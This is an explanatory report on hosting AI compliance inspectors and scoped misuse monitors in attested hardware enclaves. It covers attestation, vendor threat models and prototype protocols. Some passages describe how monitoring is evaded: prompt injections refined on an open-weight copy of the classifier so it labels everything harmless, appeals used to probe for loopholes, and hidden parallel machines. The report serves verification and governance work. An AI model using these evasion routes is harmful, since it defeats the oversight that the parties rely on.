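# Attested confidential computing as a host for answer-only inspection software

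## How an attested enclave works

Confidential computing means running a program in a sealed-off part of a processor, so that the machine's owner cannot read the program's data or alter its work, and someone at a distance can check which program it is. Cloud companies sell it mostly to customers who want to keep data from the cloud company itself. It may also help police agreements about AI. Suppose two laboratories have promised each other not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computation, and one comes to suspect the other. The training logs would settle the question, but they also record the model's design, the data mixture and every failed experiment, so the laboratory that owns them will not show them to a rival.

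A promise alone probably won't hold for long here. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that no agreement to restrict dangerous AI is viable without a way to verify compliance, because each side has strong reasons to cheat in secret, and stronger ones if it thinks the others are cheating. One solution is to have a program read the logs. The two laboratories agree on its source code, and it releases a single result, "compliant" or "not compliant". We call the program the inspector, the laboratory that owns the logs the inspected party, and its rival the inspecting party.

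Choosing where to run the inspection software is difficult because the host of an ordinary computer, meaning whoever owns or holds it, controls everything that happens there. The inspected party, as host, could swap in a program that always answers "compliant", while the inspecting party could copy the logs. A neutral company could do either, and both laboratories would have to trust that it had not. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor built to take this control away from the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives the defining properties: even the operating system cannot access the enclave's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

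### Isolation and encryption

A cloud server usually runs many customers' workloads at once, each in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor divides the real machine among them. Ordinarily, the hypervisor can read and write every byte of a customer's memory, pause the virtual machine, copy it, and decide which physical memory each of the customer's addresses refers to. The chipmaker AMD designed its SEV-SNP feature (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) assuming that the hypervisor is hostile. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains from the hardware up how the chip protects a virtual machine from the hypervisor.

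The first protection is memory encryption. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip as the main processor, generates a random key for each virtual machine. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data leaving the chip for the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Data stays unencrypted inside the chip because encrypting it at every cache access would be far too slow. The hypervisor never gets the key, so it gets ciphertext when it reads the virtual machine's memory.

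Encryption hides the data, but the hypervisor still chooses which physical page of memory is mapped to each address. It can restore an old copy of a page, or swap one page for another, without decrypting anything. An inspector that had just recorded a violation might then read a copy of the page from before the violation was recorded. SEV-SNP therefore adds the Reverse Map Table, whose entry for each 4-kilobyte page records the page's owner and the address where it should appear. The hardware checks the table every time a virtual machine accesses its private memory.

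Asad and colleagues show how the table works by tracing one attack. A virtual machine writes a secret at address A, which is held in physical page X. The hypervisor then assigns page Y to the same virtual machine at the same address and redirects A to Y. But every new assignment clears a mark in the table that only the virtual machine can set, so the next read of A fails. The virtual machine knows it had already accepted a page at A, so somebody must have changed the memory behind that address, and it should shut down. According to the white paper in which AMD (2020) introduced the feature, the resulting guarantee is that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an error.

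Intel's counterpart, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), tracks memory ownership in smaller units, with a mark for each 64-byte line. According to Intel (2026), when software outside the protected machine reads a marked line, the chip returns a fixed pattern instead of the contents.

As a compromise, Intel and AMD both use memory encryption that always produces the same ciphertext when the same data is written to the same address, so anyone who can watch the ciphertext change can learn something about the data. Wilke's doctoral dissertation at the University of Lübeck lists this among the shortcomings of the current generation of enclaves. AMD's newest chips can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor. Intel offers an optional mode that stores a check value with each line of memory, but this takes up space that would otherwise be used for correcting errors.

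### Measurement and the secret in the chip

Isolation would be of little use to the two laboratories if the host could seal the wrong program inside. So the secure processor takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, the measurement. It works page by page with SHA-384, a hash function that reduces any amount of data to 384 bits, and each result feeds into the next:

new measurement = SHA-384(old measurement, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

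The measurement changes if a single byte is altered, or if the same pages are loaded in a different order or at a different address. In a typical launch it covers the virtual machine's firmware, operating system kernel, small initial file system and start-up options, along with the initial state of the processor. It does not cover what the machine loads afterwards, but a measured kernel can extend the verification to a disk by checking it against a known hash before using it.

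The hash must come with a signature that only a genuine chip can make, because otherwise the host could send a distant party any number it liked. During manufacture, AMD burns a unique secret into fuses on each processor. The chip uses a one-way function to derive a signing key from this secret and its firmware version numbers. Each chip therefore has its own key, which changes when the firmware is updated, so a distant party can refuse signatures from versions with known vulnerabilities.

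A chain of certificates shows that the key belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD keeps a root key in dedicated security hardware and uses it to sign an intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip. The fused secret and AMD's root certificate together form the root of trust, which users must accept without further proof. AMD also offers cloud companies another kind of signing key, whose certificates do not identify the physical chip. Asad and colleagues treat the two kinds as equivalent assurance for an ordinary customer, but two rivals who had locked one particular server in a guarded room would presumably want the kind that identifies its chip.

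The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold. Here it includes the processor, the firmware of the secure processor, AMD's factory and its handling of keys, the cryptography, and all the software inside the virtual machine. It excludes the cloud company's hypervisor, operating system and administrators. Asad and colleagues say this exchanges trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". They add that researchers have already extracted the root secret behind the signing keys from an earlier generation of these chips.

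### One attestation in order

Remote attestation is the procedure by which a distant party obtains and checks the signed measurement. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, defines the roles in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* appraises that evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the result. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for the hardware, and a *reference value provider* supplies the expected measurements for the verifier to compare with the evidence.

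The messages can travel by two routes. Under the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and sends that result to any relying party that asks for it. Under the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. One machine can also be both verifier and relying party. This seems the natural choice for two laboratories that distrust each other, because neither then depends on a verifier that the other might have influenced.

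Suppose for now that a cloud company is the host, an AMD server is the attester, and AMD is the endorser. The inspected laboratory has encrypted its logs, stored them on the server, and kept the key. An attestation would then run as follows.

1. Each laboratory compiles the agreed source code for itself and computes the measurement that the result ought to give. The two programs must match to the last byte (a reproducible build), because a stray timestamp or a different version of a library would change the hash. The expected measurement becomes the reference value. Each laboratory also writes down its other conditions, such as the oldest firmware it will accept.

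2. The cloud company loads the inspector, and the secure processor measures it. Nobody has checked anything yet, unless the laboratories supplied a signed statement of the expected measurement beforehand. In that case the secure processor makes the comparison itself and will not start a virtual machine that differs.

3. The inspected laboratory, as verifier, sends a nonce, a fresh random number. A report that contains it cannot be a recording of an earlier one. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce dates only the signature. The measurement inside the report was taken at launch, perhaps weeks before.

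4. Inside the enclave, the inspector generates a new pair of encryption keys. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and passes the hash to the secure processor, over a channel that the hypervisor can neither read nor modify.

5. The secure processor assembles a report of about one kilobyte, with the measurement, the firmware versions, the security settings and the inspector's hash, and signs it with the chip's key.

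6. The verifier checks the origin of the signature. It follows the certificates from the chip up to AMD's root, which it compares with a copy of its own, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false root. It looks for the chip on AMD's list of revoked certificates, and then tests the signature itself.

7. The verifier checks the contents. A valid signature proves only that a genuine AMD chip made the report, and a program with a back door would get an equally valid one. So the verifier compares the measurement with the reference value, confirms that debugging is off and the firmware recent enough, and recomputes the hash from the nonce and the public key.

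8. The inspected laboratory now acts as relying party. It encrypts the key to its logs with the inspector's public key and sends it. The cloud company can carry the message but cannot open it, because the matching private key exists only inside the enclave. Had any check failed, the laboratory would have kept its key and the logs would have stayed unreadable.

The rival is also a relying party. It has no secret to release, but it must decide whether to believe the answer, so it repeats steps 3 to 7 with its own nonce. Both laboratories learn which program started and on what hardware. Attestation does not establish whether that program is sound or whether the logs are genuine.

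The key release in step 8 is already routine commercial practice. One use case in RFC 9334 is a manufacturer that releases the decryption key for an AI model only after the customer's device passes attestation. Cloud customers often let the cloud company act as verifier, which here would mean relying on the host for the check as well. On Google's cloud, they can now choose an outside verifier. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that an Intel service can check one of Google's enclave environments before keys are released.

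### Single programs and whole machines

Enclaves come in two sizes. Intel's older design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects part of one process. Neela (2025), in a lecture at Graz University of Technology, shows an application split into an untrusted part, which runs as usual, and a trusted part, which the untrusted part calls through a controlled gate. The operating system still runs the application but cannot access the trusted part's memory. This design suits an inspector because the trusted computing base can be small, perhaps only the code that parses the logs and applies the rule. It is less convenient, though. Gloria Z notes that early enclaves of this kind had little memory and needed software written specially for them.

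A confidential virtual machine puts a complete operating system inside the boundary, and ordinary programs run there without changes. AMD's first version, in 2016, encrypted memory, and its second, in 2017, added encryption of the processor's registers whenever control passed back to the hypervisor. Both assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. AMD's later version, SEV-SNP, was the first to assume a malicious hypervisor. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* dates its arrival to 2021, in AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors. Intel followed with TDX, which *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) places in the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon server processors.

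The larger enclave adds a whole kernel to the trusted computing base, so any flaw in the kernel is also a flaw in the inspection. SEV-SNP reduces this risk a little by dividing a virtual machine into four privilege levels. A small security monitor can run at the highest level, where even a compromised kernel cannot read its memory. An inspector that does little more than arithmetic on a log file could run in either kind of enclave, but one that uses a language model to read the logs will in practice need the larger kind and a GPU.

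### Joining a GPU to the enclave

A GPU has its own processing cores and memory, which the CPU's memory encryption does not cover. By default, it also cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so data for an ordinary device must pass through shared, unencrypted pages where the hypervisor can read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. A designer can extend the CPU's enclave to include a plain accelerator, or use an accelerator with built-in enclave features.

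NVIDIA took the second approach with its H100 GPU. The chip has its own identity, its own attestation key and a component that measures its firmware. According to Gloria Z, a program inside the confidential virtual machine fetches the GPU's attestation, the two chips set up an encrypted link, and the verifier can receive both reports in one bundle. Anyone watching the physical connection sees ciphertext. The verifier now has to appraise two sets of evidence, usually from two manufacturers, and the trusted computing base is larger. The GPU's attestation also depends on the CPU's enclave. Researchers quoted by SecurityWeek call the confidential virtual machine the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's scheme, and a break of the CPU's enclave carried over to the GPU's attestation.

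By late 2026 the hardware is easy to obtain. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on three generations of GPU (Hopper, which includes the H100; Blackwell; and Rubin) and gives performance as up to 98% of an unprotected system's. The Rubin generation extends the enclave to a full rack of 72 GPUs, 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs, and the links between them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the CPUs also have confidential computing features, so the rack does not have to rely on an AMD or Intel enclave. Attesting a rack is harder than attesting a single card. An NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, listed among its subjects the "challenge" of getting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches to attest as one system.

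Customers can also rent confidential hardware instead of buying it. In June 2026 Lugani and Narjala announced a preview of confidential virtual machines that pair AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors with Blackwell GPUs. They also announced general availability of Hopper GPUs in Confidential Space, Google's environment for parties who want to compute on pooled data without showing it to each other, which comes close to what the two laboratories need. AMD's current chips can also hide ciphertext, give an attested device direct access to private memory, and record in the attestation report whether the machine checked its memory for false addresses at start-up. These features are optional, so a verifier has to check for them.

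### What the vendors promise and what they exclude

AMD and Intel both promise broad protection against software attacks. AMD says that a hostile hypervisor cannot read a virtual machine's memory or registers, or change them without being detected, and that a remote party can confirm what was loaded. Intel makes similar promises about confidentiality, integrity and protection against replay, in which an attacker restores old data.

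Vendors explicitly state in their technical papers what they exclude. No vendor guarantees that the enclave will run, since the host can always cut the power. An inspected party acting as host could block an inspection this way, but not without being noticed. The customer is responsible for bugs in the software inside the enclave. Vendors also largely exclude side channels, such as the timing of operations or the pattern of memory accesses. When researchers published a toolkit for measuring such leaks on SEV-SNP, AMD replied in *SNPeek* that the techniques were already known, documented and out of scope.

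For an inspection, the most important exclusion concerns people who can touch the machine. AMD's 2020 paper claims protection against some physical attacks, such as removing the memory chips and analysing them elsewhere. It excludes attacks on the memory connections of a running machine, on the grounds that these are "very complex" and need considerable access and resources. Intel claims only partial confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection from replay. It claims no integrity in the standard mode of TDX, and partial integrity in the mode with check values. Confidentiality is partial because of the compromise in the encryption, which protects the data from someone who sees the ciphertext once but is weaker against someone who can keep watching as the data changes. The evidence for NVIDIA is thinner. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure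 enclave defenses* (2025) reports that all three chipmakers exclude physical attacks and that none of them makes this prominent.

AMD and Intel both kept physical attacks outside their threat models after researchers showed in October 2025 that an interposer, a device placed on the memory connections, could defeat the companies' latest enclaves. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, and Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work did not change its earlier statement on scope. However, AMD did repair another flaw that requires physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it had also placed that flaw outside its threat model. Customers may therefore get such repairs, but they have no promise of them.

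Not everyone recognises that chipmakers exclude physical attacks from what enclaves protect against. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the policy research organisation RAND, repeats a digital-asset company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the chipmakers' papers contradict. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects to the exclusion itself, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

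The vendors' position makes more sense for the market they sell to. Bertani et al. report in *Confidential Computing* that the Confidential Computing Consortium, the vendors' industry body, aims only to keep attacks on a running machine from being "economically or logically viable", and a large cloud company has little to gain from soldering probes onto its own servers to steal a customer's data. Asad and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the customer distrusts the cloud company to operate the hypervisor but trusts it to secure the building. An inspection between rivals may have nobody trusted to secure the building. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns, and the two laboratories cannot both keep the server on their own premises.

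## An inspection inside an enclave, step by step

Leaving aside for now who keeps the machine, a successful attestation would not be enough for the two laboratories to rely on the answer, even if the enclave works exactly as its vendor promises. An inspection needs seven guarantees, and an enclave provides only some of them.

| Guarantee | What the enclave provides | What the two sides must add |
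|---|---|---|
| The agreed code runs unaltered | A signed measurement, and isolation from the host's software | Source code that both can compile to the same hash |
| The inspected party's data stays secret | Encrypted memory | A program that does not leak, and a key that its owner withholds until attestation succeeds |
| The inspecting party's secret tests stay secret | Encrypted memory | A way to load the tests without letting them copy the data |
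| The data is genuine and complete | Nothing | Hashes published in advance, outside records, visits by people |
| Only the agreed answer leaves | A boundary that the host's software cannot reach across | A filter that fixes the form and size of the answer |
| The answer is fresh and nobody can forge it | A signing key, and space in the report for a nonce | Code that ties the answer to the nonce and the run |
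| A refusal or shutdown is visible | Nothing | A deadline after which silence counts as a refusal |

The enclave provides tools for controlling and signing the answer, but the agreed program has to use them. An inspector with a working output filter is *answer-only*, meaning it releases only a result whose form and size the parties fixed beforehand.

An enclave prevents the host from altering data once it is inside, and in that sense RAND's guide is right to credit enclaves with "data integrity". But an enclave does not correct logs that were false on arrival. The inspected laboratory could publish a commitment, a hash that fixes the data in advance without revealing it. The laboratory could not then edit its logs after learning what the inspector would look for, but it could have committed to false ones. Gloria Z points out that a host can also start a second virtual machine beside the attested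 one and do the forbidden work there, since neither machine can detect the other.

A shutdown is easy to notice if the answer is due on a fixed date, but its cause is harder to determine. From outside, a real power failure looks the same as a deliberate shutdown by a host hiding a violation, so the agreement would have to say how many missed answers count as a violation.

Secret tests matter because a laboratory that knows the questions can prepare for them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a clean room in which the auditor brings a test dataset and the code to run it, the laboratory brings its model's weights, and the auditor leaves with only the results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a similar prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It produced the expected benchmark results, but cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary inference on a CPU and 21.7 times as much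 as on a GPU. If the tests include code that the inspected party has never read, that code might be written to leak the data, and the only protection is a tight limit on the output.

### Yao's millionaires and the trusted model

Cryptographers have worked on part of this list since 1982, when Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without revealing their wealth. In the general form of the problem, several parties hold private inputs x₁, …, xₙ and want the value of an agreed function:

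y = F(x₁, …, xₙ)

The result must be correct, and no party may learn more about the others' inputs than y reveals. For the two laboratories, one input would be the training logs, another could be the rival's secret tests, and y would be "compliant" or "not compliant".

Secure multi-party computation, the field that grew out of Yao's problem, can in principle evaluate any such function without a trusted machine, though the overhead can make large computations impractical. It also requires an exact definition of F, which is possible for "the total computation is below the limit" but not for "these experiments look like parts of one hidden training run."

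*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a capable AI model could act as the trusted third party in cases like the second, an arrangement it calls a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the inputs and outputs. For the millionaires, the inputs would be two 32-bit integers, the prompt would ask which is larger, and the model could output only "first" or "second".

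The environment has to satisfy three conditions. The model must be stateless, retaining nothing between runs. The paths by which information enters and leaves must be fixed, and the users must be able to verify them. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. As an ideal, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into a chip. The parties would compare the chip with its blueprints by radiography, place it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and reset it by cutting the power.

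An enclave is a practical approximation of that chip, but in January 2025 Shumailov and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs still did not keep data in their own memory confidential and could not guarantee statelessness. An operator would therefore have to isolate the machine by other means and switch it off and on between users.

One of the paper's examples is close to an AI inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores private customer data insecurely, but the business does not want to show the regulator its systems. The two sides agree on a model and a prompt. The model then examines the code and the database access, and it can output only "YES" or "NO".

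Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, because they rest on the model's behaviour and cannot be reduced to a hard mathematical problem. In a small test, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check colourings of a thousand random graphs, where a colouring is correct if no two connected points share a colour. The model gave the right verdict only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually right (83%), but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. That model is long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of what an inspector could do now. However, the same model did better at writing code to check a colouring, and it is probably still best to have ordinary code apply the exact rules and use the model only for what needs judgement.

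### One run, from Plan to answer

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) presents a prototype that combines the two in this way. Penchas, Rinberg and a collaborator set out the protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper for a 2026 workshop on technical AI governance. The protocol's main application is verifiably scoped monitoring, in which an AI laboratory watches a customer's traffic for misuse and the customer can check that the laboratory watches for nothing else. The customer is the inspected party here, and the laboratory is the inspecting party.

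The two sides' interests conflict. Some business customers use AI models under zero data retention, which means the laboratory deletes each conversation after processing it. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a cyberattack into requests that each look like ordinary research, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business users of its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, and many businesses declined to use the model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Anthropic has since promised to let these customers store the data themselves.

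OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different approach, a system that looks for patterns across a customer's conversations and shows the company's staff only the category and severity of an alert. The announcement did not mention any way for the customer to check what the software looks for. Attestation could provide one. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, named it in the 2026 conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* as one of the techniques that could give stronger guarantees than policy alone.

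In Rinberg's protocol, the two sides first negotiate the instructions for the inspection. The customer needs to see and approve them because the same classifier can search conversations for bioweapon synthesis or for political affiliation, depending on its instructions. The two sides write these into a Plan, a graph of steps that specifies the inputs, computations and outputs. Some steps are short Python programs, and others are calls to a named AI model, each with a written policy that the call must satisfy. One side drafts the Plan and the other edits it, as with a contract. The prototype includes a tool that estimates how often a prompt would raise false alarms or miss real cases, which helps because neither side can test the prompt on the other's private data.

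Both sides then sign the Plan, which sets out every step in order. The laboratory cannot widen the scope without a new signature from the customer.

Next, each side checks the enclave. The prototype runs in a confidential virtual machine hosted by Tinfoil. Its developers publish the exact software image and a signed record of the measurement it should produce, and the user's software checks the attestation against that record each time it connects. Without the nonce, an attacker who compromised an enclave once could replay its old report indefinitely, as Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains.

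The parties send the Plan to a service that is already running. The measurement therefore identifies the service, which must check the two signatures and enforce the Plan. The customer should read the enforcement code as carefully as the Plan, because a flaw in that code would let the laboratory run something the customer never signed.

In the demonstration, a user next uploads a batch of her own chat messages, encrypted with the enclave's public key. For real monitoring, Rinberg proposes that the laboratory encrypt each conversation with that key as it happens and store only the ciphertext. The enclave seals the private key to the attested program on that particular chip, so after a restart only the same program on the same chip can recover it. Rinberg says this is no longer zero retention, since the logs exist and somebody could steal them, although a thief would get only ciphertext.

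This is easier than an inspection between rivals in one respect, because the laboratory served the conversations itself and already knows whether the logs are genuine and complete. The customer's problem is harder. Unless the model that serves the customer also runs in an enclave, the laboratory handles every message in readable form before encrypting it, and could keep a second copy to search for anything it liked. According to the workshop paper's abstract, the customer can verify that monitoring stays within the signed scope. This is true of monitoring inside the enclave, but the customer can't verify what the laboratory does on its other computers.

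The laboratory then submits its question. In the worked example, the Plan allows only one: what percentage of the conversations are about work, and what percentage are personal? Before the question is run on any message, an input filter checks it. The filter uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, to compare the question with the published monitoring policy. The model outputs VALID or INVALID, and an invalid question is not run.

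If the question passes, the model applies it to the conversations. In the example, the model is gemma4-31b, from Google's Gemma family. Its open weights let both sides examine it, but they also let the customer test attacks on an identical copy. The customer could write an instruction to classify everything as harmless (a *prompt injection*), refine the wording on the copy until it works, and then plant it in its own messages. Shumailov and colleagues warn of the same problem with open models.

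Rinberg suggests two defences. The Plan can list several interchangeable models and let the enclave choose one at random, so that an injection is reliable only if it works on all of them. Each side can also place its own secret detector in front of the model, which may only read the data and output very little. Both defences work mainly by raising the chance of detection. They would probably deter a customer with a contract to lose, but a government that had already decided to cheat might accept the risk.

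The result then goes through two checks. Ordinary code searches it for personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three, and then the model compares it with the policy. The laboratory receives only the totals. The code check gives the strongest guarantee in the procedure because fixed code can reduce a result to a single bit. If it does, the output of each run can reveal at most one bit, whatever the model does, though repeated runs can reveal more.

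The recipient also needs proof that the answer came from this run, because a dishonest host could attach a valid attestation report to an invented answer. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* solves this by putting a hash of the answer inside the attestation. In Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the inspector generates a signing key pair inside the enclave, includes the public key in its attestation, and signs each answer with the private key.

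### Mistakes and appeals

A model will sometimes flag an innocent customer. Rinberg argues that for every false accusation there is some context that would clear the accused party, and that this party has the best reason to find it. The protocol therefore gives the accused party a period to respond. It can submit a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelling that triggered the flag, and have the inspector run again. It can also propose a second question, for example to check whether an apparent reference to a public figure is the name of an internal product. Both kinds of appeal run inside the enclave under signed prompts, so neither side can use them to take data out or widen the scope. Rinberg thinks that with appeals available, the parties can accept a more sensitive classifier, which misses less.

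This seems reasonable for a misspelled name. It is riskier when the customer is guilty, because each appeal is another chance to find an edit that defeats the classifier. Rinberg proposes recording every attempt, failed or successful, in a public ledger, so that a party searching for a loophole leaves evidence.

The ledger creates a small problem because it includes free text written by a model that has just read the secret data. For each successful appeal, this model, which runs inside the enclave, publishes a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name". These summaries go beyond a yes or no, so two rivals who wanted a strictly answer-only inspector would have to replace them with a fixed set of categories.

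### What the prototypes have been through

Rinberg's prototype runs its example Plans from start to finish in a real enclave, but it is still a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, a restart may erase the Plans and the data, and no motivated adversary has tried to break it. The prototype shows that commercial hardware can run such a protocol, but gives little evidence of how well the protocol would withstand attack.

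Rowstron's design provides some of the guarantees about the data. The inspected party hashes every file before the audit begins, and the inspector stops with an error if a file does not match its hash. The inspector may answer only true, false, unsure or error, and the inspected party limits the number of questions. Both sides sign a running hash of everything that passes between them. An injection hidden in the files might still fool the inspector, but the evidence would remain in the files and in a record the inspected party had signed.

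Rowstron tried this on 21 published computer science papers, treating their code as private and asking whether it implemented what the paper described. The enclave was emulated, and the inspector sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model outside the enclave, so the experiment tested the quality of the model's judgement but not the secrecy of the data. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly reported every time that the code did not match. With the right papers, it gave five unexpected answers on whether the code implemented the paper and produced its results, but these seemed correct when Rowstron looked into them.

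Vaguer questions gave less stable results. Three of the questions concerned only the code, such as whether an average programmer would consider it production quality. Across the 21 papers, 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed between the two experiments, although the code had not. Rowstron attributes the changes to borderline cases. If an inspection used an equally vague question, a laboratory might pass one week and fail the next on identical logs. A newer model might answer more consistently, but the parties could also avoid much of the problem by agreeing on a more precise question.

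Rinberg says the parties using the prototype have to trust the enclave hardware and its attestation, and trust the model to classify familiar kinds of input faithfully. The design allows for parties who will try to exploit the model, but assumes that neither wants to be caught cheating. Rinberg also accepts that two ordinary users might be happy with a rented Amazon server because they both trust Amazon, while an arrangement between the United States and China would need a much closer look at the hardware and software.

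An inspection can fail even if the chip and the model are trustworthy. Even a very capable model could not work out how a laboratory allocates its computers if the enclave never received that information, and a successful check on one set of data does not prove that nothing else is going on. Rinberg's solution is to send people from an independent evaluator such as METR, which has already placed a tester inside Anthropic. The evaluator would get access to the laboratory's data and some of its code, decide which questions were worth asking, and turn them into automatic checks that might release one bit a week. It would return from time to time to confirm that the checks were still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions. Two rival laboratories would have to find an evaluator that both were willing to let in, which is part of the difficulty that the enclave was supposed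 to remove.

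## The case for using today's commercial enclaves

A company that already invites outsiders to test its models is an easier case for an enclave than two rival laboratories, which are about the hardest. The company and its testers both want the test to go ahead, and neither is likely to spend millions on stealing from the other. Harack (2026), who studies international AI agreements at Oxford, argues in *AI Verification* that existing confidential computing products are "probably enough to get us started with verification" for work of low to medium sensitivity, in which he includes commercial AI models. For state secrets he would want something stronger, such as a data centre that both sides oversee.

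The argument looks strongest when compared with the access evaluators have now. Most AI companies give them black-box access, so they can question a model and read its replies but cannot examine its weights, its training data or the methods behind it. Companies are reluctant to show more because evaluators would remember what they saw. An answer-only program avoids this problem by inspecting the material itself and giving evaluators only the answer.

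Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a company could prepare for questions it has seen, and a test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) finds that current arrangements protect the evaluators' side especially badly. An evaluator who now types secret prompts into the company's own interface loses nothing by sending them to an enclave instead, even one that the company might be able to break. This reasoning doesn't apply to the company's weights, because most companies show those to nobody outside, so any new arrangement adds some risk.

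Others also think the technology is ahead of its use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those anyone has set up. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a way to let evaluators study a model's internal computations, calls the underlying enclave technology "production-ready" but says the measuring tools on top of it still need building and testing. In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on other people's private data. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the work will cover evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, sometimes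 for national security reasons.

### Customers who pay for the security work

Governments would struggle to make the largest AI companies build inspection equipment, particularly quickly. Gloria Z argues most fully that governments may not have to. Companies already sell AI services with the promise that the provider cannot read the customer's data, and they back that promise with attestation. When a customer's app opens a session with such a service, it checks the enclave's attestation and sets up an encrypted channel, which is very close to what an auditor's computer would do.

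To sell the service, the company must solve much of the auditor's problem. It has to run models too large for one enclave, secure a complicated software stack, and let outsiders examine the code without revealing proprietary techniques. Gloria Z hopes AI governance could then add a checklist to systems that companies had built for profit, instead of asking them to give up profit for compliance.

Demand for commercial enclaves seems real. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run private AI clouds in production, and guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are building their own. In June 2026 Lugani and Narjala announced that Apple's service, Private Cloud Compute, would also run on Google's cloud, using Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple is now prepared to process its customers' requests in enclaves on Google's machines, even though the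 two companies compete in phones. A messaging company that serves banks told Google that it could not have moved those banks to the cloud without confidential computing. Customers like these would complain loudly if an enclave failed, and the vendor would have good commercial reasons to fix it.

But customers pay only for the protection they need. They want GPU support, low overhead, published source code and attestation that works without an expert, all of which would benefit an inspection. Few of them worry about physical attacks. AMD and Intel kept these attacks out of scope even after the interposer research of October 2025, while this market was growing, so demand had evidently not given them enough reason to change. Despite the hopeful account of demand, Gloria Z concludes that the biggest remaining problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. Paying customers seem unlikely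 to ask for such audits.

### Early trials with public data

OpenMined's main tool is PySyft, open-source software that lets one organisation propose a computation on another's private data. The data's owner first publishes mock data with the same format as the real data but invented contents. The other organisation writes code, tests it on the mock data and submits it to the owner, who reads it and either approves it or sends it back.

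In an early trial, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, let an outside evaluator use PySyft to check whether a private training dataset contained information about three biological agents. The agents were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. This trial is the closest to an answer-only inspection because its ultimate aim was a yes or no. The evaluator's keyword search covered more than 200,000 documents and flagged about 60. It found 79% of the relevant documents for the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* but only 57% for influenza, and about four in five documents it flagged for influenza were false alarms.

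This trial did not use an enclave. EleutherAI hosted the data, ran the query and reviewed the results before releasing them. It lists as future work a way for the evaluator to confirm that the agreed query ran on the promised data.

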